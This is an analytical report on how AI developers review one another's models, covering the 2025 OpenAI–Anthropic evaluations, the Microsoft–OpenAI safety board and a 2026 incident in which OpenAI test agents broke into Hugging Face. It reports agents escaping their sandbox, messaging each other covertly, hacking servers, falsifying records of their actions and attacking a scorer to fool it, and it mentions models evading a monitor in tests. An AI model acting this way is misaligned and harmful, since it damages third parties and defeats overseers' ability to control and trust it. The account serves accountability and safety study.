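Both companies warned against precise comparisons. Anthropic ran most of its tests in software it had built for Claude. That software passed instructions for using tools as plain text, whereas OpenAI's models normally use a dedicated mechanism for this. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, which Bowman and colleagues attributed to their own set-up. They thought the errors made the results of the deception tests less clear but did not substantially change the findings on misuse and sycophancy.

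Testing a rival's model with the wrong tools can make the model look either worse or better. When Anthropic tested whether models could evade a monitor, the Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's, which suggested that Claude was the greater risk. Anthropic attributed most of the gap to its testing software, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between steps and so made them less capable. A poorly designed test of a dangerous ability can therefore make the reviewed developer's model look safer than it is. This is a bad error in a safety review because the developer has no reason to complain about it.

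OpenAI's tests had a different bias. Many of the prompts it gave Claude came from people hired to attack OpenAI's own models. OpenAI itself pointed out that this favours Claude, since the attackers had searched for the weaknesses of other models. OpenAI also put its own models at a disadvantage in a test that asked models to teach mathematics without giving away the answers. Its models can receive instructions in a separate "developer message", which Claude lacks. With that message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, but OpenAI used the results without it so that every model worked under the same conditions.

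Testers have to choose between running models under identical conditions and running each in its best set-up. Identical conditions are better for ranking models, but a customer deciding whether to use GPT-4.1 cares how it behaves when set up properly. If the companies had been arguing about a release, each could have defended the method that suited it. The engineers in the invented dispute raised a similar objection when they complained that the trial version lacked a monitor.

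### Where the two companies disagreed

Neither company publicly rejected the other's results. They differed in what they emphasised and, on one question, in what they seemed to value.

In its summary, Anthropic highlighted misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which it understood to be among OpenAI's most widely used models. Its examples included the models helping to plan terrorist attacks. OpenAI wrote that the findings on misuse broadly matched its existing work on reducing disallowed content, "such as hate speech or illicit advice", and it put more emphasis on o3's good results. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have thought the problem much milder, though OpenAI linked to Anthropic's report and recommended reading both.

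The question of values concerned refusals. OpenAI acknowledged that Claude's frequent refusals kept its hallucination rate very low, but thought they limited the model's usefulness. On the short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so the main difference was how often they answered. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions, another answers 90, and each gets half of its answers right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses half a point, the model that answers more often does better, with a score of 22.5 against 7.5. If a wrong answer loses 2 points instead, the model that answers less often does better, with −15 against −45.

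More testing can't settle that kind of disagreement, because the two sides could agree on every test result and still want different models. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba offered a compromise in which OpenAI's models would probably refuse more and Anthropic's would answer more (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). Anthropic thanked OpenAI for evidence on alignment, robustness and instruction following, but didn't mention factual refusals.

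The companies also had different impressions of the work involved. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run overall and wanted common software to make the next round easier. Anthropic thought direct coordination took a lot of work and expected it to remain a small part of its safety testing. It thought publishing its tests for anyone to use would scale better, and had already released some.

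### What changed afterwards

Both companies reported improvements in newer models, but neither showed that the exercise had caused them.

| Finding | What the reviewed developer later reported | Link to the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with misuse | Significant improvement in GPT-5 | OpenAI gave part of the credit to a new training method of its own |
| GPT-4.1 and other OpenAI models were sycophantic | Substantial improvement in GPT-5 | OpenAI described this as work already under way |
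| Claude Opus 4 cooperated with misuse and was sycophantic | Significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Opus 4.1, plus changes to system prompts | Anthropic claimed no causal link |
| Claude models refused many factual questions | Nothing specific | None |

Anthropic's tests are unlikely to have had a strong effect on GPT-5, because they ended in early July and OpenAI launched the model in early August. A company can adjust a model in a month, but OpenAI attributed the improvements to longer-running research. The evidence for the improvements also comes from each company's own testing. It would have been a better check for each company to rerun its original tests on the other's new models.

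The exercise most clearly benefited the companies' own tests. Anthropic wrote that evaluating OpenAI's models had helped it improve its tools, and OpenAI wrote that the exercise had led it to re-examine some of its evaluations. Both claims are plausible because each company reported flaws in its own methods, but neither listed what it had changed.

Neither company reported that a finding had delayed or changed a release. All six models were already available to customers, so a finding could at most have led to a repair or a withdrawal, and neither company asked the other for either.

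### The access that Anthropic withdrew

After the tests but before publishing the results, the companies disagreed over a different use of Claude. WIRED's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access at the end of July. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5. He said this breached Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products.

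OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, told WIRED that companies routinely evaluate other AI systems to measure progress and improve safety. She called the decision disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) summarised OpenAI's defence as a claim that it had been testing Claude and not training on it.

Zaremba told Zeff that the cut-off wasn't connected with the joint exercise, and Zeff reported that the access had belonged to another team at OpenAI. Nulty's explanation mentioned only the breach of terms. Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers who ran the tests, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* described the collaboration as intriguing given the quarrel, but offered no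 evidence that one had affected the other. The dates are consistent with Zaremba's account. Anthropic had finished its tests weeks before the cut-off, and both reports came out as planned about a month after it.

Anthropic also had a commercial motive independent of the exercise. It had earlier restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding company, after rumours that OpenAI would buy the company. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said at the time that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

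Even if the two events were unrelated, they show how hard it is to separate safety testing from competitive research. WIRED's sources said that OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing, and had also tested how Claude responded to prompts about self-harm, child sexual abuse material and defamation. The second set of tests looks much like a safety evaluation, but OpenAI could also use the results to adjust its own models, the kind of benefit that Anthropic's terms are meant to deny a competitor.

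Nulty said Anthropic would keep OpenAI's access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. But Anthropic didn't answer WIRED's question about how the restriction would affect that work, and The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* said it was unclear whether OpenAI would still qualify. In a joint review without a contract, the reviewed developer can decide which tests count as safety work and end access if it disagrees with the reviewer. There is no sign that Anthropic used this power to influence OpenAI's findings, but a reviewer that depended on access would have to consider the risk of losing it before publishing harsh findings.

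### Sharing warnings without sharing models

The Frontier Model Forum's members avoid most of this problem because they share warnings about vulnerabilities and threats but not their unreleased models, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted. Under the Forum's rules, recipients may use the information only for safety and security. This separates safety uses from competitive ones, a distinction OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't agree on. The distinction is easier to make for a short warning than for open-ended access to a model.

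In OpenAI's tests, rephrasing a forbidden question in the past tense worked to varying degrees against the safeguards of both companies' models. This suggests that members of a joint review would benefit from warning each other when one discovers such a trick. Each could then test its own model the same day.

The Forum's scheme depends on members choosing to report the faults they find. In the 2025 exercise, each developer looked for faults in a competitor's models and published what it found, including some faults that the reviewed developer might have preferred to describe more gently. The Forum can spread known facts quickly, but it gives members little help with safety disputes, because a member that thinks another has underestimated a risk in an unreleased model has no way to check.

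### The agreement that didn't follow

Zaremba and Carlini both hoped for more joint testing, covering more subjects and future models. There is no public record of a second round, but in September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had tried to arrange something more formal.

Accounts conflict on how far the talks got. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* and Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* described them as still under way. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal had reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons". Ehsan relied on another outlet's summary, so his account is third-hand. But The Information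 wrote in its headline that the companies "neared" a deal, and its opening places the idea in "the recent past", which fits an abandoned deal better than one still being negotiated.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety issues. OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said this had been going on for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). This work could lead to joint testing, but it isn't evidence of it.

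The reported terms would have addressed some of the weaknesses of the 2025 tests. Rai described a legally binding agreement under which each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and would not retain the data from its tests. A contract could have stopped either company from cutting off access at will. But it apparently would have set terms only for access and data, without requiring either company to act on findings, and it would again have covered models already on sale.

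The ban on keeping data would have made disputes between the companies harder to settle, because the transcripts are the main evidence of whether a result is sound. OpenAI found its grader's mistakes by rereading old answers. A reviewing developer that had deleted its transcripts would have to run the test again, perhaps on a model that had since changed. The reviewed developer still has good reason to want the data deleted, since a rival can use a large collection of its model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation. The companies could address both concerns by leaving the transcripts with the reviewed developer or an independent body until any dispute was over.

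Ehsan offered several explanations for the collapse, but these are guesses if the reasons are unknown. One is that revealing where its model fails hurts a developer immediately, while the safety benefit is spread across everyone. Another is liability. Elon Musk, who has proposed that rivals review models before release, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous" if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag.

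Higher damages for ignoring a rival's written warning could lead a developer to repair a fault, but could also discourage it from joining a review. Suppose, using invented figures in millions of dollars, that there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault, which would lead to an accident one time in ten. The accident would cost the developer 100 in damages, or 300 if a rival had warned it in writing. Repairing the fault would cost 15. Without a review, the developer doesn't know about the fault and expects to lose 10 if it exists, or 2 overall. With a review, a developer that received a warning would expect to lose 30 by ignoring it, so it would pay 15 for the repair. Joining the review would therefore cost the developer 3 on average (20% of 15), compared with 2 if it stayed out.

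Some developers might still want the warning a review could give them, since an accident can cost much more than the damages a court awards. If an accident would cost a company another 100 in lost customers, the expected loss without a review would rise to 4, and the review would be worth having. Ehsan argued that requiring every company to take part would remove the disadvantage of going first.

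### What one exercise says about settling disputes

The 2025 exercise is good evidence that competitors can examine each other's models, criticise them in public and correct some of their own mistakes. The best example is OpenAI's handling of the jailbreak scores. The result favoured its own models, but OpenAI told readers that most of the difference was an error, which suggests it was not only trying to embarrass its rival.

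This is weaker evidence about safety disputes, because the companies had little to lose by being reasonable. Each could answer criticism of an old model by pointing to a new one. Neither faced a deadline or threatened to go to a regulator. In the invented dispute, the developers easily agreed on the 6% figure but got stuck on whether the repair should take one week or six. OpenAI and Anthropic did not go on to negotiate how quickly to fix the problems they found.

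They also had more evidence than reviewers of a new model would. Customers had already been using the models for a while, which somewhat reassured Bowman and colleagues that further major surprises were unlikely. Before a release, two companies would have to judge a disputed result without that experience, and the reviewed developer would lose sales every week the decision took.

The exercise can't rule out mutual leniency either. Each report contained real criticism, which is evidence against a simple agreement to keep quiet, but each company also chose what to test and publish, knowing that the other was doing the same. Outsiders can rerun the tests that Anthropic has released, though not necessarily with the filters relaxed. Both companies also volunteered, and each may have expected its models to do fairly well. A developer that knew its model had a serious fault would have had much less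 reason to take part.

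## The Microsoft–OpenAI safety board and the Hugging Face investigation

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, no release depended on the results. Two other cases had more at stake. In the first, Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint board to review models before release, and Microsoft then tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public without the board's approval. In the second, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done. For each case, this section covers what the parties disputed, who could compel whom, what the review changed, and whether an authority acted regardless of the review.

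### A safety board shared by business partners

Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with OpenAI. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and the board reviewed any model that reached one before its first release or "downstream deployment", such as its use in another company's product. Part of the board's job was to find out what the model could do. Microsoft said the board's processes began in 2021, well before any law required them, and that the companies had used them for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

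The board's members came from Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither company seems to have published the members' names, the number of seats, or what happened if the two sides disagreed. Microsoft called the process a review, while press accounts describe a board that had to approve a model before release.

The companies still had to decide which releases needed the board's approval. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes a disagreement over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Altman told his chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that the legal department had said the model didn't need to go to the board. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied saying this.

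### The test in India

In June 2024, the New York Times published claims by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine, containing the unreleased GPT-4, in India without the joint board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

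Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, with the approval of a predecessor of the board. Microsoft later acknowledged that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's prior review. Shaw's mention of a predecessor seems inconsistent with Microsoft's statement that the board's processes dated from 2021.

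According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 added that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, the partners disagreed in advance about whether the model was ready for the public, and Microsoft, which had the product, prevailed.

A small live test exposes its users to much the same faults as a launch would. Microsoft might nevertheless have thought that such a test was not yet a deployment. If a review agreement covers "release" without defining it, the company that wants to move faster can decide whether a test counts.

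Even if the contract was clear, OpenAI was in a weak position to enforce it. It could have sued Microsoft or withheld the model, but Microsoft was its main investor and supplied its computing power. In January 2023, shortly after the tests, Microsoft announced a new investment, which the press reported as $10 billion. Microsoft also needed OpenAI, since it had no comparable model for Bing. When partners depend on each other this much, both stand to lose from a dispute, so each has a reason to overlook a breach. OpenAI didn't make the breach public, though there is no direct evidence that it kept quiet to protect the investment.

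OpenAI's directors didn't learn of the breach from management either. Hagey recounts that an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a long board meeting and mentioned it. The public learned of it from a former employee, about a year and a half after the test. When all the members of a joint board work for the two partners, none of them is responsible for telling outsiders that a partner has ignored the board.

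No regulator is known to have acted over the Indian test. The FTC examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in 2024, but Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the inquiry was about competition. It's also unclear what the board changed in the models it did review. The board may have delayed or improved the main release of GPT-4, but neither company has published a decision that would show this.

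It is also unclear whether the board continued, changed its name or lapsed. When the companies renegotiated their partnership in October 2025, OpenAI gained more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere and Microsoft gained the right to pursue the most advanced AI independently. Their public summary of the new terms didn't mention the board. Depending less on each other would make it easier for either company to object to the other's plans, but it would also make them more like ordinary rivals, with less reason to share unreleased models.

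### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking skills. The benchmark gives an AI agent (a model that uses tools and works largely on its own) flawed software. The agent has to exploit the flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran these tests with weaker safeguards than its products have. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have been impossible.

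Agents that were stuck found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store, which they also used to reach the internet. They then used exposed login credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

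OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed the software store. The security team rebuilt it, incidentally wiping the messages, and testing resumed. OpenAI says the leaders who handled that outage didn't know about the message board or what it meant. The company and the authorities later disagreed mainly over whether it should have stopped the tests sooner.

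### An outside review on agreed terms

OpenAI investigated the breach itself, with advice from the security company CrowdStrike. It also brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. This outside review was voluntary. Neither organisation was a rival of OpenAI or had the power to demand anything from it.

According to The Decoder, METR had just asked for broad access in such investigations, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Its 29 July agreement with OpenAI provided neither.

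*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the terms of the investigation. The investigators could examine seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour, and limited the period under study to 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

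OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report, but it agreed at the outset that the reviewers could describe the scope and general terms of their work. It allowed them to publish 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning; their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100. The reviewers stated that, except where the public report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

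METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, spending credits worth about $400,000. The three reviewers needed this access because they couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in a few days. They searched the material using agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the activity in the incident, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. The analysis agents made errors that the reviewers didn't catch for some time, and the reviewers couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

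The reviewers couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Shutting it down may well have been a sensible precaution, but it kept the reviewers from testing how the model would behave under different instructions.

Access improved as the work went on:

| | As first arranged | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Time at OpenAI | Two days | Six days over three visits |
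| Agent transcripts | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| Limit on the analysis model | 40 million tokens a minute | 400 million tokens a minute |

OpenAI had collected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they would have over-represented agents that took part in it. Most of the later transcripts came from a search for any agent that had used the message board, which gave the reviewers a much better basis for estimating how many agents joined the attack and how many did not.

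OpenAI provided this second set after the reviewers noted the gaps in a draft. The reviewers had no right to more data, but they could tell readers what was missing, and OpenAI may have preferred a stronger report to one that stressed the gaps in its evidence. OpenAI may also have acted out of goodwill, since Wijk and colleagues found its staff forthcoming.

They also acknowledged that they were under pressure, because a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. They said this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

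### Two reports on one day

OpenAI and the reviewers published separate reports on 26 August. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the reviewers' was 91, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

The reviewers concentrated on the agents. They found that about 1,200 had used the message board and that 700 of those had joined the attack. Some had also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. More than 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications, all small and easy to spot.

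OpenAI covered a longer period, from the first messages in May to the agents' takeover of part of its own research network in July. It acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It also said that its current system for monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but that it hadn't been running such monitors on these tests. Forlini noted that the report left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

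The outside review may have had its clearest effect on the account of the agents' motive. In its first account of the breach, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. The reviewers found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce any flag. But the agents wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the software worked so that they could fool it.

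In its August account, OpenAI still called the search for solutions a primary driver, but it also explained that many agents already had the right flag and continued because of the scorer. The reviewers say their work partly informed OpenAI's report, so they may have prompted the change. But OpenAI was studying the same transcripts and could have reached this explanation on its own.

The remedy depends on why agents break into a company. Hiding the answers better should help if they do it to find answers, but if they do it to make cheating look legitimate, the developer also has to change how it rewards them and protect its own records from tampering.

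There is less reason to credit the review with OpenAI's fixes. OpenAI announced tighter controls on 21 July, eight days before it reached an agreement with the reviewers, and their work did not cover its fixes. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had also paused some training, put its largest planned training run on hold and required monitoring of the agents' reasoning in more of its tests. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The reviewers may have influenced some of these decisions privately, but OpenAI attributed the decisions to its own investigation and to concern about a more powerful model, Astra.

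No outsider checked OpenAI's account as part of this review. Greenblatt noted that the reviewers didn't see the company's report before publication and that confirming its claims wasn't their role. Because the two reports were published together, a reader could easily have assumed that the reviewers had confirmed OpenAI's claims.

### The authorities did not wait

Several authorities had begun to act before the reports appeared.

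| Date in 2026 | Voluntary process | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 21 July | | The FTC takes early steps in a broad inquiry into AI companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its agents' role | |
| 29 to 31 July | OpenAI and the reviewers agree terms, and the first visit takes place | House Democrats request a briefing |
| 4 August | | News breaks that 15 state attorneys general have told OpenAI to preserve its records |
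| 26 August | Both reports appear | |
| 9 September | | Two senators send OpenAI detailed questions |
| 30 September | | The FTC confirms its investigation |
| Mid-October | | The FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 November | | California sues OpenAI |

The early requests focused on questions outside the review's scope. House Homeland Security Democrats (2026) asked why OpenAI had failed to detect the attack as it happened. The states' demand covered all records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). In August, Representative Casar's office published a letter complaining that OpenAI hadn't released the relevant logs and calling for hearings and a full congressional investigation.

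According to a follow-up letter from Representative Casar's office, OpenAI then defended itself to lawmakers by citing its own publications and the outside review by METR and Redwood. This did little to answer questions about detection or negligence, which the reviewers had agreed not to examine.

The Senate investigation began two weeks after the reports. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that he cited the reviewers' findings on the scale of the attack and criticised the limits on their work, including the redactions and their inability to question the main model. His most serious charge was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue, though the reviewers had not determined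 when the company knew.

On the same day, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote in a letter from his office (2026) that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures. OpenAI's spokesman replied to the senators' inquiries that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

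The voluntary review therefore didn't prevent the Senate investigation, and it supplied some of the evidence for it. The review probably didn't cause the investigation, because lawmakers had been demanding answers since July and Hawley might have acted on OpenAI's own report alone.

The FTC's investigation has even less connection with the review. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says the agency opened it in the summer. A person with knowledge of the inquiry said its first steps came before OpenAI's July disclosure, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. A report published five weeks after that disclosure can't have caused or prevented the investigation.

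The authorities might have acted faster or more harshly without the review. One incident is not enough to tell, because there is no similar breach in which the developer refused to give outside reviewers access.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits

The FTC can demand documents that OpenAI would rather not share. In mid-October it sought records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials, from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before, alleging that it violated consumer protection law.

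Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), citing CBS News, reported that the FTC also planned to request information from METR, one of the reviewers. Such a request might reveal details that OpenAI kept out of the published report. That would help the FTC, but a developer that expects an evaluator's private notes to reach a regulator has one more reason to limit what the evaluator sees.

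California's lawsuit goes furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. According to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), the company replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address misaligned activity and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has found.

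The complaint says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but made only 27 public, according to an NBC News report relayed by SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. These figures are one side's claim in a lawsuit, and they may not count the same kinds of event. If they are accurate, official investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. METR and Redwood couldn't have established this because their agreement didn't cover whether there was a wider pattern.

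The state also says in its complaint that about 700 agents took part in the attack, the same number the reviewers published. It may have obtained the figure elsewhere, but a developer that reads the complaint will see how easily a candid outside report could help someone sue it. The Frontier Model Forum's warning that fear of lawsuits makes companies less open seems to apply here.

California wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and secure its test environments, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. It could count many more violations, for example one for each misleading statement to a consumer. But the order to improve safety would probably matter more than the money.

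OpenAI says it has already begun much of that work. But it can relax its own rules if they slow research too much, whereas it would need the court's permission to depart from an order. No ruling in the California case or finding from the FTC had been reported by early December 2026.

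## The review schemes proposed in 2026 and the limits set by competition law

While the authorities pursued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, the heads of the leading AI companies were proposing ways to check one another's models or have outsiders check them. These proposals are weak evidence of what each leader would accept in a review, because a scheme is easy to propose and whoever proposes it may expect rivals to turn it down. They still show roughly where the companies' positions overlap. Competition law limits how far the companies can act on that overlap, because it restricts agreements between rivals even when their purpose is safety.

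The table compares four proposals with the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning together.

| Scheme | Access | Timing | Who decides | Route to escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk (July) | Rivals get the unreleased model | A week or two before release | The developer | The government, if the developer isn't working on a flagged problem |
| Hassabis (July) | A permanent body tests the model | Before release | Depends on the powers the body receives | Depends on the powers the body receives |
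| Amodei (September and November) | Independent auditors, with developers coordinating on tests | During training or before release | The government, in serious cases | An order blocking training or a release |
| Paris Call (November) | Some independent testing | No timetable | Each company | No penalties announced |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Third-party tests, perhaps some by the Authority itself | Before release | Undecided | Undecided |

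### What each proposer would accept

Elon Musk's scheme gives competitors the largest role. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Musk wanted the leading companies to hold a safety call every few weeks, starting immediately, and to give one another access to each new model for a week or two. The government would step in only if a company had flagged a problem that the developer wasn't working to fix. Musk doubted that officials who don't build frontier models could tell whether one was fit for release.

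A week or two is five to ten working days, at most half of what an independent evaluation often needs under the evaluators' voluntary standard. The condition for calling in the government is a bigger weakness. In the invented dispute, the reviewed developer offered to add a monitor, while its rival wanted the model retrained. The offer would probably count as working on the problem, so the government would stay out. Musk's scheme therefore covers a developer that ignores a warning but provides no way to settle a disagreement between companies over whether a remedy is enough.

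Early access also has commercial value. A company that sees a rival's model two weeks before customers do can change its own launch date, price or advertising. Musk's xAI would have to give rivals access to its own models in return, so the exchange would most help whichever company was behind at the time.

In a June executive order, the government asked companies to let it look at unreleased models voluntarily. OpenAI has accepted such early access at least once. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it previewed the capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol to officials before launch. The company called this a short-term step that it didn't expect to become standard, and said it was the best path to a broad release within weeks. So OpenAI would accept this kind of review when it speeds up a launch, but the example is weak evidence of what it would do if officials asked for a delay.

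In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American organisation that would check leading models before release. He based the idea on FINRA, the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he expected the industry to provide most of the money because the organisation would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power. Google would therefore help pay for the organisation that examined its models, but would not control it alone.

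A body like this could start as voluntary and become compulsory later. Developers that expected compulsory tests would have less reason to make concessions beforehand, as with the annual audit in Illinois. But they would have a good reason to join early, because the first members would probably write the tests that everyone later had to pass.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei would accept the strongest outside power of the three. His November essay showed that he would even let the government block training or releases. In September he had called for companies to slow down together, and he wanted the US government to allow this by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as reported in The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The Straits Times reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the idea of a slower pace.

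Amodei's offer depends on what his competitors do. In June, Anthropic had written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same in a way it could verify. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's argument that pausing alone would only change who was in front. That is probably true, but a conditional promise does not require Anthropic to do anything until the others accept, so the company can make the offer sincerely and still feel confident that it will never have to pause.

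### The Paris Call

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a written declaration. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. According to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), the other two commitments concern accountability across the AI industry, and information sharing with early warnings.

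BetaKit reported that the companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, to warn others early, and to shut systems down when something goes wrong. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

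The directory could reduce the silence after a review. If the companies in the invented dispute had to publish the 6% figure, outsiders would no longer have to guess whether the reviewers had found anything. How much the directory helps depends largely on who decides what is sensitive. It also wouldn't show whether 6% was too high, because the signatories agreed on no shared limits for risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

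France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the declaration, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting. Others can still sign.

Google didn't sign the declaration, but that doesn't mean it rejects outside testing before release. It has helped plan the Standards Authority, which would support such testing. Google may have objected to another part of the text, or to signing a declaration that the American government hadn't signed.

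Musk, Hassabis, Amodei and the companies that signed in Paris would all let someone outside the developer test a model, but they disagree about who decides what happens after the test. Musk and Amodei are furthest apart. Musk would keep the government out unless a developer neglected a known problem, while Amodei would let it block a release. Because a joint safety review needs agreement only on access, it's easier to set up than any scheme with power over releases, but it may leave a dispute about remedies unsettled.

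### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a standards body before Amodei's September call, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

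As of early December 2026, it's safest to assume that the Authority doesn't exist yet. One news aggregator has described it as already launched, but none of the three companies appears to have announced this, and the September reports describe only a plan with a tentative name.

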